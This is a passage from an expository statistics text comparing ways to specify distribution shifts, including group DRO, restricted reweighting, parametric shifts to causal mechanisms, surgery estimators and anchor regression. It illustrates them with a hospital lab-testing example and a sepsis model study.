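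Reweighting only the inputs assumes that P(Y | X) stays fixed. This is reasonable when people produce the labels by looking at X, as when annotators judge whether two words are similar. It is doubtful for reoffending, because income and location may affect the outcome, vary between groups and be missing from the records. Duchi and colleagues therefore add a bound on how much unrecorded variables can change the expected loss at a given X. A bound of zero gives the input-only set, and as the bound grows the method approaches free reweighting. The user has to supply this number too, and it cannot be determined from the data.

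The set can also be too large. A maker of image software might care about shifts in where photographs come from but not about every possible change in their content. The weights can then depend on location alone, with the rest of the image treated as part of the outcome.

### Reweighting known groups

Group DRO needs no smoothness assumption, because the user sorts the training records into groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define the shift set as all mixtures of m groups:

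$$Q=\sum_{g=1}^{m} a_g P_g,\qquad a_g\ge 0,\quad \sum_g a_g=1.$$

The expected loss is linear in the proportions a_g, so the adversary can maximize it by putting all the weight on one group. The worst-case loss is therefore the highest average loss of any group. There is no radius or share q to choose, and the model needs the group labels only during training.

Sagawa and colleagues define one group for each combination of the outcome and an attribute that should not affect the prediction. Their Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, which gives four groups of bird type and background. Most waterbirds appear on water, so a network can classify most pictures by the background. Because the outcome helps define the groups, changing their proportions can change P(Y | X). For example, a new mixture might have a higher proportion of waterbirds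 among the pictures with land backgrounds, which the input-only set excludes.

Sagawa and colleagues also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender, and MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another and may rely on words such as "never". They compared group DRO with ordinary training and with the simpler method of sampling every group equally often.

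| Dataset | Smallest group | Ordinary training: average, worst group | Equal sampling: worst group | Group DRO: average, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 97.0%, 63.7% | 88.0% | 93.5%, 91.4% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.9%, 47.8% | 83.3% | 92.9%, 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.8%, 66.4% | 64.8% | 81.4%, 77.7% |

In these 2019 results, accuracy rises substantially for the worst group but falls by between 1.4 and 3.5 points on average. Equal sampling comes close to group DRO on the images but fails on MultiNLI, apparently because it overemphasises a rare group. Group DRO adjusts the weights as the losses change.

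The gains depend on regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly. A large network trained to convergence fits nearly every record in every group, so the adversary has almost no training loss to reweight. In that setting, group DRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst CelebA group. With a much stronger penalty on parameter size, group DRO reached 86.7% and ordinary training 37.8%. Even a well-chosen shift set can therefore fail to improve worst-group accuracy if the model memorises its training data.

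### Latent classes and a limit on their proportions

If any mixture of groups is allowed, the possible distributions for Waterbirds include one in which every picture shows a waterbird on land, although such pictures make up 1.2% of the training data. Hu and colleagues instead let the group proportions vary only within an f-divergence ball, and they keep the distribution of inputs and outcomes within each group fixed. They call the groups latent classes, but the user, not the method, assigns each training record to a class. Their experiments used a KL radius of 0.5, while including the distribution with only waterbirds on land would take a radius of about 4.5.

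For the Pearson divergence and a small radius ρ, the worst-case loss has a simple form:

$$R+\sqrt{\rho}\,\sqrt{\sum_z P(z)\,(R_z-R)^2},$$

where R is the ordinary average loss and R_z is the average loss in class z. The second square root is the standard deviation of the loss between classes. Free reweighting penalises all variation in the loss, including noise within a class, whereas this formula penalises only a failure to treat the classes alike. Hu and colleagues suggest estimating the two terms separately and raising the radius until the average loss becomes too high.

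They propose several ways of forming classes. The simplest uses the outcome itself, which protects against a disease becoming more or less common. Another uses subtypes, such as influenza A, B and C within a general diagnosis of flu. A third groups records by when and where they were collected, on the theory that records from the same situation will become more or less common together.

Their 2018 experiments show that the loss of ordinary accuracy varies widely. On census data, training against changes in class proportions lowered the worst-case error rate from 30.4% to 19.1%, while the ordinary error rate rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. On a website-phishing dataset, the worst-case rate fell slightly with no loss of ordinary accuracy. But on images of letters grouped by subtype, the worst-case rate fell from 52.1% to 43.0% while the ordinary rate almost doubled, from 17.5% to 34.2%. On satellite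 images with changing class proportions, the ordinary rate rose by seven percentage points and the worst-case rate did not improve. Both measures use the same classes and radius as the training, so the results show the tradeoff when the user has described the shift correctly, but give no evidence about shifts within a class.

### Reweighting one conditional distribution

None of these sets contains only changes in a hospital's testing policy. The input-only set excludes such changes because they alter the relationship between illness and the inputs. Reweighting groups defined by illness and testing would include them, but it would also include hospitals with far more ill patients.

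Subbaswamy and colleagues handle this case with their division into immutable variables Z, mutable variables W and the rest, V, in which only P(W | Z) may change. To bound the size of the shift, they look for the worst subpopulation that makes up a share q of the data. Let h(W, Z), a number between 0 and 1, be the fraction of records with given values of W and Z that enter the subpopulation, and let μ(W, Z) be the expected loss at those values. The worst-case loss is

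$$R_q=\sup_{h}\;\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[h(W,Z)\,\mu(W,Z)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_P\big[h(W,Z)\mid Z\big]=q.$$

Under free reweighting, the subpopulation must contain a share q of the data as a whole. Reweighting only chosen parts requires it to contain a share q of the records at every value of Z. If Z is age and illness, the subpopulation takes the same fraction of ill 70-year-olds as of healthy 30-year-olds, so the distribution of age and illness cannot change. In an experiment with a real diagnostic model and q = 0.6, Subbaswamy and colleagues found that the worst shift in the inputs substantially altered patients' ages, while the worst shift in test ordering did not.

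When Z is empty, the formula gives two related sets. If W contains all the inputs, it gives the set of Duchi and colleagues. If W is a group label, it gives shifts in group proportions with weights of at most 1/q.

The dual also changes in one place. The single threshold η becomes a function of Z:

$$R_q=\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\eta(Z)+\frac1q\big(\mu(W,Z)-\eta(Z)\big)_+\Big].$$

At each value of Z, the expected loss exceeds η(Z) for a share q of the records. η(Z) is therefore a conditional quantile, which analysts can estimate by quantile regression. The formula takes the worst fraction separately at each Z and averages the results using the original distribution of Z.

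In the laboratory-testing example, Z is illness, W is the test order and V is the lab value. The model misclassifies all untested ill patients, about 7% of tested ill patients, about 69% of tested healthy patients and no untested healthy ones. With q = 0.54, the thresholds are 0.07 for the ill and 0 for the healthy. The worst-case error rates are 53% for the ill and 34% for the healthy, or 44% overall. The worst policy tests half of the ill and half of the healthy, so test orders are unrelated to illness.

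Free reweighting gives about 46% at the same q, so the restriction makes little difference there, but it matters more for smaller q. At q = 0.25, free reweighting reaches an error rate of 100%, since it can put all the weight on misclassified patients. The conditional set reaches only 84%, the error rate under the worst possible testing policy, which tests all healthy patients and no ill ones. That extreme policy is still in the set, and whether to admit it depends on the size of q.

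### Estimating the worst case without bias

The dual contains two unknown functions, μ and η. The obvious method is to estimate μ with a model that predicts the loss from W and Z, estimate the threshold η by quantile regression, and insert both into the formula. This works well when W and Z take only a few values. When they include detailed variables such as age and medical history, an analyst needs flexible machine-learning methods, which converge slowly and smooth out extremes by design. If the fitted μ understates the highest expected losses, the estimated worst case will be too low.

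Subbaswamy and colleagues add a correction. After simplification, their estimate is

$$\hat R_q=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\hat\eta_i+\frac1q\,\hat h_i\,(\ell_i-\hat\eta_i)\Big],$$

where ĥ is 1 if the predicted loss exceeds the fitted threshold and 0 otherwise. The actual loss ℓ has replaced the predicted one, which now serves only to decide which records belong to the worst subpopulation. Mistakes in that decision mostly concern records near the threshold, where including or leaving out a record makes little difference. Small errors in the threshold also cancel. Raising it by a small amount c adds c to the first term and removes about c from the second, because the selected share is close to q. The method also splits the data into folds and takes the fitted functions for each fold from the other folds, so that no record influences its own prediction.

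Statisticians call such an estimator debiased. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, the same rate as if the analyst knew μ and η exactly, and that the error is approximately normal in large samples. This gives confidence intervals. The proof requires four main conditions:

- The loss must not have too heavy a tail.
- The fitted functions must converge to the true ones.
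- Their largest errors must shrink faster than N^(−1/3).
- At each value of Z, the expected loss must have a positive density at the threshold.

If the fitted functions converge to the wrong target, the estimate may too. If they converge too slowly, the estimate may still converge to the right value, but the confidence intervals may be wrong.

The density condition fails whenever W is a discrete variable, such as a test order, because the expected loss then takes only a few values at each Z. Adding random noise between 0 and a small number ε to the predicted losses before fitting the threshold fixes this and changes the target by at most ε. The sepsis study below used ε = 0.00001.

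The 1/√N rate is much faster than the rate for the input-only set, but the two results concern different tasks. Duchi and colleagues train a model, whereas Subbaswamy and colleagues evaluate a finished one. Having many variables is also still a problem, because the faster rate assumes that the fitted functions converge fast enough. Small subpopulations remain hard to assess in either case, because the variance formula contains a factor of 1/q² and smoothing may hide a rare kind of patient with a very high loss.

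*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) later uses the same statistical idea for a different purpose, to test whether a model's performance has fallen in particular subgroups and whether a change in the inputs or in the outcome given the inputs is responsible. It recommends debiased estimates because they can give valid tests. For outcome shifts, it must also round one of the estimated functions to a fixed number of levels, because a yes-or-no rule in the formula would otherwise prevent the debiasing.

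### The sepsis study

Subbaswamy and colleagues applied their method to models that diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The data came from 278,947 emergency-department encounters over four years at Hospital A, where 2.1% of encounters involved sepsis. The models used 17 features from vital signs, laboratory tests and demographics. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and set aside 10,000 patients for the evaluation. They let test ordering change and held age, gender and sepsis status fixed.

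They then compared the predicted worst-case accuracy with the model's actual accuracy at Hospital B, which belongs to the same network. Doctors ordered a lactate test for 11% of patients at Hospital A and 23% at Hospital B. In the worst subpopulations for Hospital A, the ordering rate rose as q fell, reaching 23% at q = 0.39. If the set described the difference between the hospitals, accuracy at B should have been no lower than the worst-case accuracy at that q. Accuracy at B was lower than at A, but it was about equal to the worst-case estimate and well within the 95% confidence interval.

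An accuracy at Hospital B clearly below the interval would have shown that something outside the set had harmed the model. The check was one-sided, because any higher accuracy would also have been consistent with a worst-case bound. The theory does not predict such a close match, since Hospital B's doctors had no reason to order tests in the way that is worst for this model, so the match may be partly a coincidence.

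The hospitals also had different rates of sepsis, which adds to that doubt. The method assumes that this rate stays fixed, but it was 2.1% at Hospital A and 2.8% across the 96,574 encounters at Hospital B. A rule that never diagnosed sepsis would be 97.9% accurate at A and 97.2% accurate at B, even with no change in test ordering, so some of the observed fall may come from the higher rate of sepsis. Age distributions were very similar, and women made up 42% of patients at A and 39% at B.

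Comparing one pair of hospitals can show that one model's loss at one site was compatible with the estimate. This checks a single point on the curve, which Subbaswamy and colleagues found using B's ordering rate. A buyer who doesn't know the next hospital's ordering rate would have to choose q some other way. The comparison also cannot show how the method performs under other kinds of shift, or at hospitals outside the network with different records and procedures.

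Subbaswamy and colleagues used the same evaluation to compare models. They had trained a second random forest with a causal method to be stable under changes in test ordering, and it did increasingly better than the original as q fell. The difference was statistically significant only under severe shifts, with q of 0.1 or less. They also compared the original model with qSOFA, a simple warning score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and level of consciousness. The original model was significantly more accurate at every q, even though the subpopulations were the ones on which it did worst. High accuracy is easy to reach here, because a model can miss every case of sepsis and still be right for about 98% of patients.

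The worst subpopulations also show when the model is likely to fail. As q fell, the correlation between having sepsis and receiving a test weakened, as in the laboratory-testing example. Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that the model will perform worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively. They still consider it safe under a broad range of ordering patterns, because even doubling the ordering rate reduced its accuracy only slightly. The data provide little evidence about missed diagnoses under a shift, because only about 200 of the 10,000 patients had sepsis, and only about 80 of those 200 remain in the subpopulation at q = 0.39.

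The study's causal reading depends on what is in Z. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that a shift in P(W | Z) corresponds to a real change in policy if there are no hidden common causes and Z contains every variable that W does not affect. Their Z omits heart rate, breathing rate and temperature. If doctors respond to any of these when they order a lactate test, the omitted vital sign has the same effect as the unrecorded symptom in the laboratory-testing example. The causal reading therefore requires that ordering depend only on illness and demographics, as their causal graph assumes. Adding vital signs to Z would relax this requirement, but the analyst would have to estimate the threshold as a function of more variables.

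Records from the new site may not show which part of the distribution has changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines this problem using a model that predicts which customers will leave. When the mix of customers changed, reweighting the old records to match the new inputs gave an accurate estimate of the model's performance. When a fault in merging data tables changed the recorded activity but not the customers' behaviour, reweighting had a much larger error. Another method, which shifts the recorded values and keeps the old outcomes, did well under the merging fault but badly when behaviour changed. Both methods did badly when several changes happened together, as may have happened at Hospital B.

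## The case for parametric changes to named mechanisms

Reweighting one conditional distribution specifies which part of the data may change, but not how. If test ordering may change, Subbaswamy and colleagues' set contains every ordering pattern that the share q permits, including patterns in which doctors test healthy patients more and ill patients less. Thams and colleagues want the user to specify the form of the change too. The user names the mechanisms that may change, writes a function that describes how each one changes, and limits the values of its few parameters, δ. The shift set contains one distribution for each permitted value of δ, and δ = 0 gives the training distribution.

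This approach relies on the view, described by Thams (2022) in *Causality and Distribution Shift*, that a shift is an intervention on a causal model, which changes how one or more variables are generated and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. For example, a drug may have much the same effect in two health systems even if their doctors give it to very different patients. Thams concedes that this stability is an assumption, and that writing it into a specific model may oversimplify. The approach is attractive because people often know something about the mechanisms. Oberst's 2023 thesis, *Towards Rigorously Tested & Reliable Machine Learning for Health*, describes the aim as using "domain knowledge of plausible variation across environments".

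### More testing for everyone

An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and the logarithm of the odds is its log-odds. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns log-odds back into a probability. In the laboratory-testing example, the log-odds of a test are −1 for healthy patients and 1 for ill ones:

$$P(O=1\mid Y)=\sigma(-1+2Y).$$

This gives the testing rates of 0.27 and 0.73. A general rise or fall in testing adds the same number to everyone's log-odds:

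$$P_\delta(O=1\mid Y)=\sigma(-1+2Y+\delta).$$

With δ = 1, the log-odds become 0 and 2, so doctors test 50% of healthy patients and 88% of ill ones. The proportion of ill patients stays the same, as does the distribution of lab values given illness and the test order. Each patient's weight is therefore the new probability of the doctor's decision divided by the old one:

| Patients | Old probability, given illness | New probability, given illness | Weight |
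|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, tested | 0.269 | 0.500 | 1.86 |
| Healthy, untested | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.68 |
| Ill, tested | 0.731 | 0.881 | 1.20 |
| Ill, untested | 0.269 | 0.119 | 0.44 |

The weights average 1 among the healthy and 1 among the ill, so the share of ill patients does not change. The model's accuracy falls from 75% to 74%. It misses fewer ill patients, because fewer of them go untested, but it raises more false alarms among the healthy. Under the opposite change, δ = −1, doctors test 12% of the healthy and 50% of the ill, and accuracy falls more, to 69%. Thams and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with the cross-entropy loss, which also depends on the model's confidence.

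Log-odds are less familiar than probabilities, but they make changes in rare and common events easier to compare. Thams and colleagues consider two events with probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.6. Adding 0.1 to both makes the first event about a thousand times as likely, but raises the second event's probability only to 0.7. The change in log-odds that raises 0.6 to 0.7 would raise 0.0001 to about 0.00016.

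A user can also choose δ without thinking in log-odds. Thams and colleagues prove that when the same δ applies to everyone, the overall rate always rises with δ, so each achievable rate corresponds to exactly one δ. If a doctor says that testing might fall from 50% of patients to 40%, a simple numerical search gives δ ≈ −0.51.

### Different changes for ill and healthy patients

No single δ describes the sparing hospital, where doctors test fewer ill patients but as many healthy ones as before. That change requires two numbers:

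$$s(Y;\delta)=\delta_0(1-Y)+\delta_1Y.$$

Thams and colleagues call s a shift function and add its value to the log-odds. The sparing hospital has δ₀ = 0 and δ₁ = −1, which lowers the testing rate for ill patients to σ(0) = 0.5. A shift function can also depend on age, either linearly or nonlinearly. It must equal zero when δ = 0 and be twice differentiable in δ.

The shift function can also multiply the existing log-odds by 1 + δ, which changes how selective doctors are. With δ = 1, they test 12% of healthy patients and 88% of ill ones, and the model's accuracy rises to 87%. With δ = −1, they test half of each group, so an order no longer carries any information about illness. The three functions give different worst cases even when every parameter has the same range, from −1 to 1:

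| Change in testing | Worst testing rates (healthy, ill) | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same change in log-odds for everyone | 0.12, 0.50 | 69% |
| Separate changes for healthy and ill | 0.50, 0.50 | 56% |
| More or less selective testing | 0.50, 0.50 | 56% |

The policy of testing half of each group is also the worst case in Subbaswamy and colleagues' set when q = 0.54. So in this example, a formula with separate changes for the two groups gives no better worst case than restricted reweighting. The improvement from 56% to 69% comes from linking the groups, on the assumption that a hospital's testing of ill and healthy patients rises or falls together. Restricting q alone cannot express that assumption. Thams and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary.

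A shift function may depend on a variable that had no influence on the mechanism in the training data. Suppose doctors at the original hospital order tests without regard to age, but another hospital might adopt a guideline that favours testing people over 60. The user can add δ to the log-odds of testing for patients over 60 only. This is valid as long as the added variable is not an effect of the one that changes. Age meets this condition, but the lab result does not, because it exists only after a doctor has ordered the test.

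### The conditional exponential family

The same method works for variables other than yes-or-no decisions, provided that the changing mechanism belongs to a conditional exponential family. As Thams and colleagues define it, a variable W with causes Z belongs to such a family if

$$P(W\mid Z)=g(W)\exp\big(\eta(Z)^{\top}T(W)-h(\eta(Z))\big).$$

Here T(W) is a list of features of W, called sufficient statistics, and η(Z) gives the strength of each feature for patients with causes Z. The function g does not depend on Z, and h makes the probabilities add up to 1. To shift the mechanism, the analyst replaces η(Z) with η(Z) + s(Z; δ). The shift function s has only a few parameters, but η can be any function of Z, so the analyst can estimate η with a flexible machine-learning model.

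For a binary variable, this form imposes no restriction. Let p(Z) be any probability that W = 1, and choose

$$\eta(Z)=\log\frac{p(Z)}{1-p(Z)},\qquad T(W)=W,\qquad g(W)=1,\qquad h(\eta)=\log(1+e^{\eta}).$$

For W = 1 the formula gives e^η/(1 + e^η), which is p(Z), and for W = 0 it gives 1 − p(Z). If the probability is 0 or 1, the log-odds are infinite, which Thams and colleagues allow.

A categorical variable, such as blood group, works in the same way. T(W) has one entry per category, equal to 1 for the category that occurs and 0 for the others. Each entry of η(Z) is the logarithm of the corresponding category's probability. After a shift, the analyst gets the new probabilities by exponentiating the shifted entries and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Any set of probabilities fits this form.

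The family does restrict continuous variables. If g is constant and T(W) = (W, W²), for example, W must be normally distributed at every value of Z, although its mean and variance may depend on Z in any way. The family also includes Poisson distributions for counts, where adding δ to η multiplies the expected count by e^δ, and gamma distributions for some positive quantities.

The user still has to choose a sensible scale for the change. In an example from Thams and colleagues, a measurement has a variance of 1 in one group and 0.001 in another. Raising both means by 1 moves the first group by one standard deviation and the second by about 32. Adding 1 to the first entry of η instead raises each mean by its group's variance, so the means rise by 1 and 0.001. A change to the variance needs a function that keeps the variance positive.

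### What the analyst has to model

Thams and colleagues divide the joint distribution into mechanisms that may shift and factors that stay the same:

$$P(V)=\prod_{i=1}^{m}P(W_i\mid Z_i)\;\prod_{j}P(V_j\mid U_j).$$

V is the set of all variables, the Wᵢ are those whose mechanisms may shift, and the Vⱼ are the rest. The analyst needs to know which variables make up each Zᵢ and usually has to estimate ηᵢ(Zᵢ). The factors in the second product need no model, because they are the same before and after the shift and so cancel out of the weights. In the testing example, the analyst estimates how often doctors test healthy and ill patients but does not have to model the distribution of lab values. The advantage is greater with images, where an analyst can change how common glasses or beards are without modelling the pixels.

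Several mechanisms can shift at the same time, each with its own function and parameters, and their weights multiply. In the sepsis study, Subbaswamy and colleagues held the rate of sepsis fixed, but a parametric set can include its rise from 2.1% to 2.8% as well as the change in test ordering. The rise shifts the log-odds of sepsis by about 0.3. It gives sepsis patients a weight of 1.33 and other patients 0.99, and the analyst multiplies these by the weights for test ordering.

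This approach differs from earlier work that used exponential families for robust training. *Distributionally Robust Parametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation* assumes such a family for the outcome given the inputs, and relies on a formula for the KL divergence between two members of the family.

### Every parametric shift is a reweighting

Dividing the shifted distribution by the original one cancels the factors that stay the same, and the functions gᵢ cancel as well. This leaves

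$$w_\delta=\prod_{i=1}^{m}e^{s_i^{\top}T_i(W_i)}\;\frac{e^{h_i(\eta_i)}}{e^{h_i(\eta_i+s_i)}}.$$

Each ηᵢ and sᵢ takes its value at the patient's own Zᵢ. For test ordering, the formula becomes

$$w_\delta=e^{s\,O}\,\frac{1+e^{\eta}}{1+e^{\eta+s}}.$$

An ill patient has η = 1, so with s = 1 the weight of a tested ill patient is e(1 + e)/(1 + e²) = 1.20, as in the table above. An exponential is positive, so no weight is zero. Thams and colleagues conclude that every shifted distribution has the same support as the training distribution.

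Supporters of free reweighting and supporters of parametric shifts therefore disagree about which reweightings to allow. Naming mechanisms does not overcome the support limit. If doctors at the original hospital never test children, their log-odds of testing a child are minus infinity, and no finite δ changes that. The set also excludes a hospital that abolishes the test, because no finite δ gives tested patients a weight of zero, although a large negative δ can come arbitrarily close.

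The hospital that tests more patients, with δ = 1, has a KL divergence of about 0.09 from the original hospital. Its largest weight is 1.86, so it belongs to the free reweighting set with q of about 0.54. The model's error rate is 26% at this hospital and about 46% under the worst free reweighting in that set. No testing policy could produce that worst reweighting.

However, a parametric set does not always fit inside a set with capped weights. The new analyser reads 0.3 higher on every sample. A parametric set can describe this shift with only one parameter, but a set with capped weights excludes it, no matter how large the cap is.

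The sets also differ greatly in how many directions the distribution can move. With 10,000 records, free reweighting has 9,999 dimensions, because the weights must average 1. The uniform change in testing has one dimension, and the separate changes have two. If we plot the testing rate for healthy patients against the rate for ill patients, the possible policies fill a square. Unlimited separate changes reach every point inside it, while the uniform change traces a single curve from testing nobody to testing everybody.

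The number of parameters in a fully flexible shift grows quickly with the number of variables. A binary variable with k binary causes needs 2^k parameters if its probability may change separately for every combination of causes. Thams and colleagues use such shifts for eight attributes in an experiment with computer-generated faces, which takes 31 parameters in total. Reweighting all combinations of the experiment's nine attributes would take 511. A variable with 20 binary causes would need more than a million, so the user would have to choose a simpler shift function.

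### Shifts that the set leaves out

A set with so few dimensions can easily miss a real change. If a user expects testing to rise or fall for everyone together and lets δ range from −1 to 1, the worst-case accuracy is 69%, but the model's accuracy at the sparing hospital is only 64%. That hospital tests 38.5% of its patients, which is well within the range of overall testing rates in the set. The guarantee fails because the fall in testing there affects only ill patients.

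Allowing larger values of δ would not bring the sparing hospital into the set, because that hospital lies off the curve. A KL ball with a large enough radius, by contrast, includes any shift with a finite divergence. A user of a parametric set therefore has to get the form of the change right as well as its size. More flexible functions reduce the risk of choosing the wrong form, but they also admit more implausible distributions. In the testing example, adding a second parameter brings the sparing hospital into the set but lowers the worst-case accuracy from 69% to 56%.

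The user can also write a shift function only for variables in the data. If the records have no column for language, no δ can make patients who speak little of the local language more common, but free reweighting can. Missing causes are also a problem, because Thams and colleagues assume that the data include everything needed to describe the changing mechanism.

With images, the user can also change only how recorded attributes are distributed, such as how often older men are bald or how often people wear glasses. The method holds the distribution of images given their attributes fixed, and Thams and colleagues acknowledge that it does not immediately extend to changes in that distribution. If the data record which camera took each picture, the user can make one camera more common. But a new camera that makes the same faces look different would change the images themselves, and no exponential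 family with a few parameters is likely to describe the pixels well.

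## The case for predictors trained against causal interventions

Thams and colleagues use their shift sets to test a trained model. Other researchers use named mechanisms to decide what a model should learn. Some want a predictor that relies only on relations that hold under any change in those mechanisms, however large. Others limit the size of the change and let the predictor use relations that may change slightly.

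### Relations that survive any change

Invariant causal prediction (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2016) needs data from several environments, such as hospitals or years. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as a search for a subset of the inputs such that the outcome's distribution, conditional on that subset, is the same in every environment. The direct causes of the outcome form such a subset if the mechanism for the outcome never changes and no hidden variable interferes.

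Sometimes no useful subset of the inputs has a stable relationship with the target. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, describe a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the records omit, raises the risk of both lung cancer and heart disease, so doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers, at rates that vary between hospitals. Aspirin use is therefore a sign of smoking, and so of cancer, but how strong a sign depends on the hospital. Dropping aspirin from the inputs doesn't help, because the link between chest pain and cancer also depends on how many patients take aspirin. The only stable subset is the empty one, and a model with no inputs predicts the same risk for every patient.

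Their surgery estimator removes the unstable mechanism instead of the variable. It predicts as if someone had set each patient's aspirin use from outside, which causal notation writes as do(A):

$$P(T\mid C,do(A))\;\propto\;P(T)\,P(C\mid T,A).$$

The formula no longer includes the prescribing mechanism, so aspirin no longer counts as evidence of smoking. The formula still accounts for the possibility that aspirin is why a patient with cancer feels no pain.

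The user draws a causal diagram and marks the mechanisms that may change. Surgery then considers every intervention that sets at least the variables those mechanisms produce. Hidden causes can make it impossible to compute an intervention's result from the training data, so an algorithm first checks which results are computable. Surgery keeps the computable result that predicts best on held-out records. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that surgery finds stable predictors in strictly more cases than a search over subsets of inputs, including cases where the mechanism for the outcome itself changes.

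Applied to the laboratory-testing example, surgery gives P(Y) P(L | O, Y). Half of all patients are ill, so it classifies a tested patient as ill when the lab value L is above zero and has to toss a coin for an untested one. The first section showed that training against every possible testing policy cannot distinguish this rule from tossing a coin for everyone. Surgery selects it without any worst-case search. Its accuracy can be compared with that of the original model, which uses test orders freely:

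| Testing policy | Original model | Surgery estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Original hospital (27% of healthy, 73% of ill) | 75% | 60% |
| Sparing hospital (27% of healthy, 50% of ill) | 64% | 57% |
| Half of each group | 56% | 60% |
| Everyone | 62% | 69% |
| All healthy patients and no ill ones | 16% | 60% |

The surgery estimator never performs very badly, but it does 15 percentage points worse at the original hospital and is still behind at the hospital that orders tests sparingly. It moves ahead only when a test order is weakly associated with illness or is associated with its absence. Similarly, on the real records in the sepsis study, a forest trained for stability did significantly better only under severe shifts.

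Subbaswamy and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile where failures are dangerous. A method that protects against changes up to some size gives no guarantee beyond it, and nobody knows in advance how much the next hospital's policy will differ. Thams and colleagues reply that such predictors can be overly conservative when shifts are limited in size. Their example is a model that ignores all information about testing and predicts illness from age alone.

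### Anchor regression

*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) limits the change that the predictor is trained against. The method needs an anchor, a variable that shifts the others in the system but is not affected by them, such as the date, the site or the experimental batch. The anchor has to be in the training data, but the trained model does not use it to make predictions.

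The method splits the prediction error into the part that a linear function of A can explain, written P_A, and the remainder. It then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y-X^{\top}b))^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_A(Y-X^{\top}b))^2\big],$$

where Id leaves the error as it is and b holds the coefficients. With γ = 1 the two parts add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is least squares. A larger γ penalises errors that rise and fall with the anchor. As γ grows without limit, the method approaches two-stage least squares, which economists use to estimate causal effects. With γ = 0 it ignores all variation due to the anchor.

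The penalty has an exact meaning as a shift set. Rothenhäusler and colleagues assume linear structural equations, in which the anchor adds a term MA to the inputs X, the outcome Y and any hidden variables H. The matrix M holds the effect of each anchor on each variable. A shift replaces MA with another vector v, and the change then passes through the unchanged equations. They prove that the objective above equals the worst-case squared error over

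$$C^{\gamma}=\big\{v:\;vv^{\top}\preceq\gamma\,M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^{\top}]\,M^{\top}\big\}.$$

The symbol ⪯ means that the left side is no larger than the right in any direction. The set contains shifts along the directions in which the anchor moved the training data, up to √γ times their typical size in that data. The result also holds for random shifts if v is independent of the noise in the equations. Training takes little computation, because an analyst can take the part of each variable that A explains, multiply it by √γ, and run ordinary least squares on the resulting data.

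### A worked example

Let A and H be independent standard normal variables, with

$$X=A+H,\qquad Y=X+H.$$

The causal effect of X on Y is 1, and H is a hidden common cause. A predictor with slope b has the error Y − bX = (1 − b)A + (2 − b)H. If a shift changes the second moment of A, its average square, from 1 to m, the squared error becomes

$$(1-b)^2\,m+(2-b)^2.$$

The error grows with m, so the worst case over all shifts with m up to γ is at m = γ. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best slope,

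$$b=\frac{2+\gamma}{1+\gamma}.$$

Least squares corresponds to γ = 1 and gives a slope of 1.5. Protection up to γ = 5 gives a slope of 7/6, and unlimited protection gives the causal slope of 1.

| Second moment of A | Least squares, slope 1.5 | Anchor regression, slope 7/6 | Causal slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training data) | 0.50 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
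| 11 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 5.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The causal slope has the same error everywhere because the anchor drops out at b = 1. But it ignores what X reveals about H. A high X suggests a high H, which raises Y further, so a slope above 1 predicts better as long as A does not vary far more than H. The causal slope doubles the error on the training distribution, and at m = 5 it is still worse than the slope of 7/6. The best achievable worst-case error is γ/(1 + γ), which is below the causal slope's error of 1 for every finite γ, so the causal slope is the best choice only if the shift is unbounded.

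Both slopes rest on the same causal model, so the causal slope is more conservative only because it assumes no limit on the size of the shift. But an assumed limit can be too low. If someone trains anchor regression with γ = 5 and the second moment m of A rises to 20, its error is a quarter higher than the causal slope's and keeps growing with m. Subbaswamy and colleagues worry about this risk.

Protecting a predictor against shifts sometimes doesn't reduce its accuracy on the training distribution. If H affected X but not Y, and Y were X plus independent noise, every γ would give a slope of 1. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call coefficients that are the same for every γ "anchor stable". They prove that, under certain conditions, coefficients are anchor stable if those for γ = 0 and unlimited γ agree. The error is then the same under every shift in the anchor's directions. In the worked example,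 these two slopes are 2 and 1, so the coefficients are not anchor stable.

The gain on real data was modest in their original experiments. They predicted 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington from temperature, humidity and wind speed, with each day as a separate level of the anchor. They wanted to do well on difficult days, so they looked at high percentiles of the daily error. At the 90th percentile, the best γ was about 2 and gave an error 10% lower than least squares. They chose this γ using the test days themselves, so a user who had to choose it beforehand might gain less.

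### Linearity, and the directions in the data

Anchor regression can protect against values that no reweighting of the training data would produce. If A is always either −1 or 1 in training, the set for γ = 5 still includes a shift that adds 2.24 to X. Protection against such a shift depends on the linear equations continuing to hold outside the range from −1 to 1. If the effect of X on Y levels off at high values, the proof does not apply.

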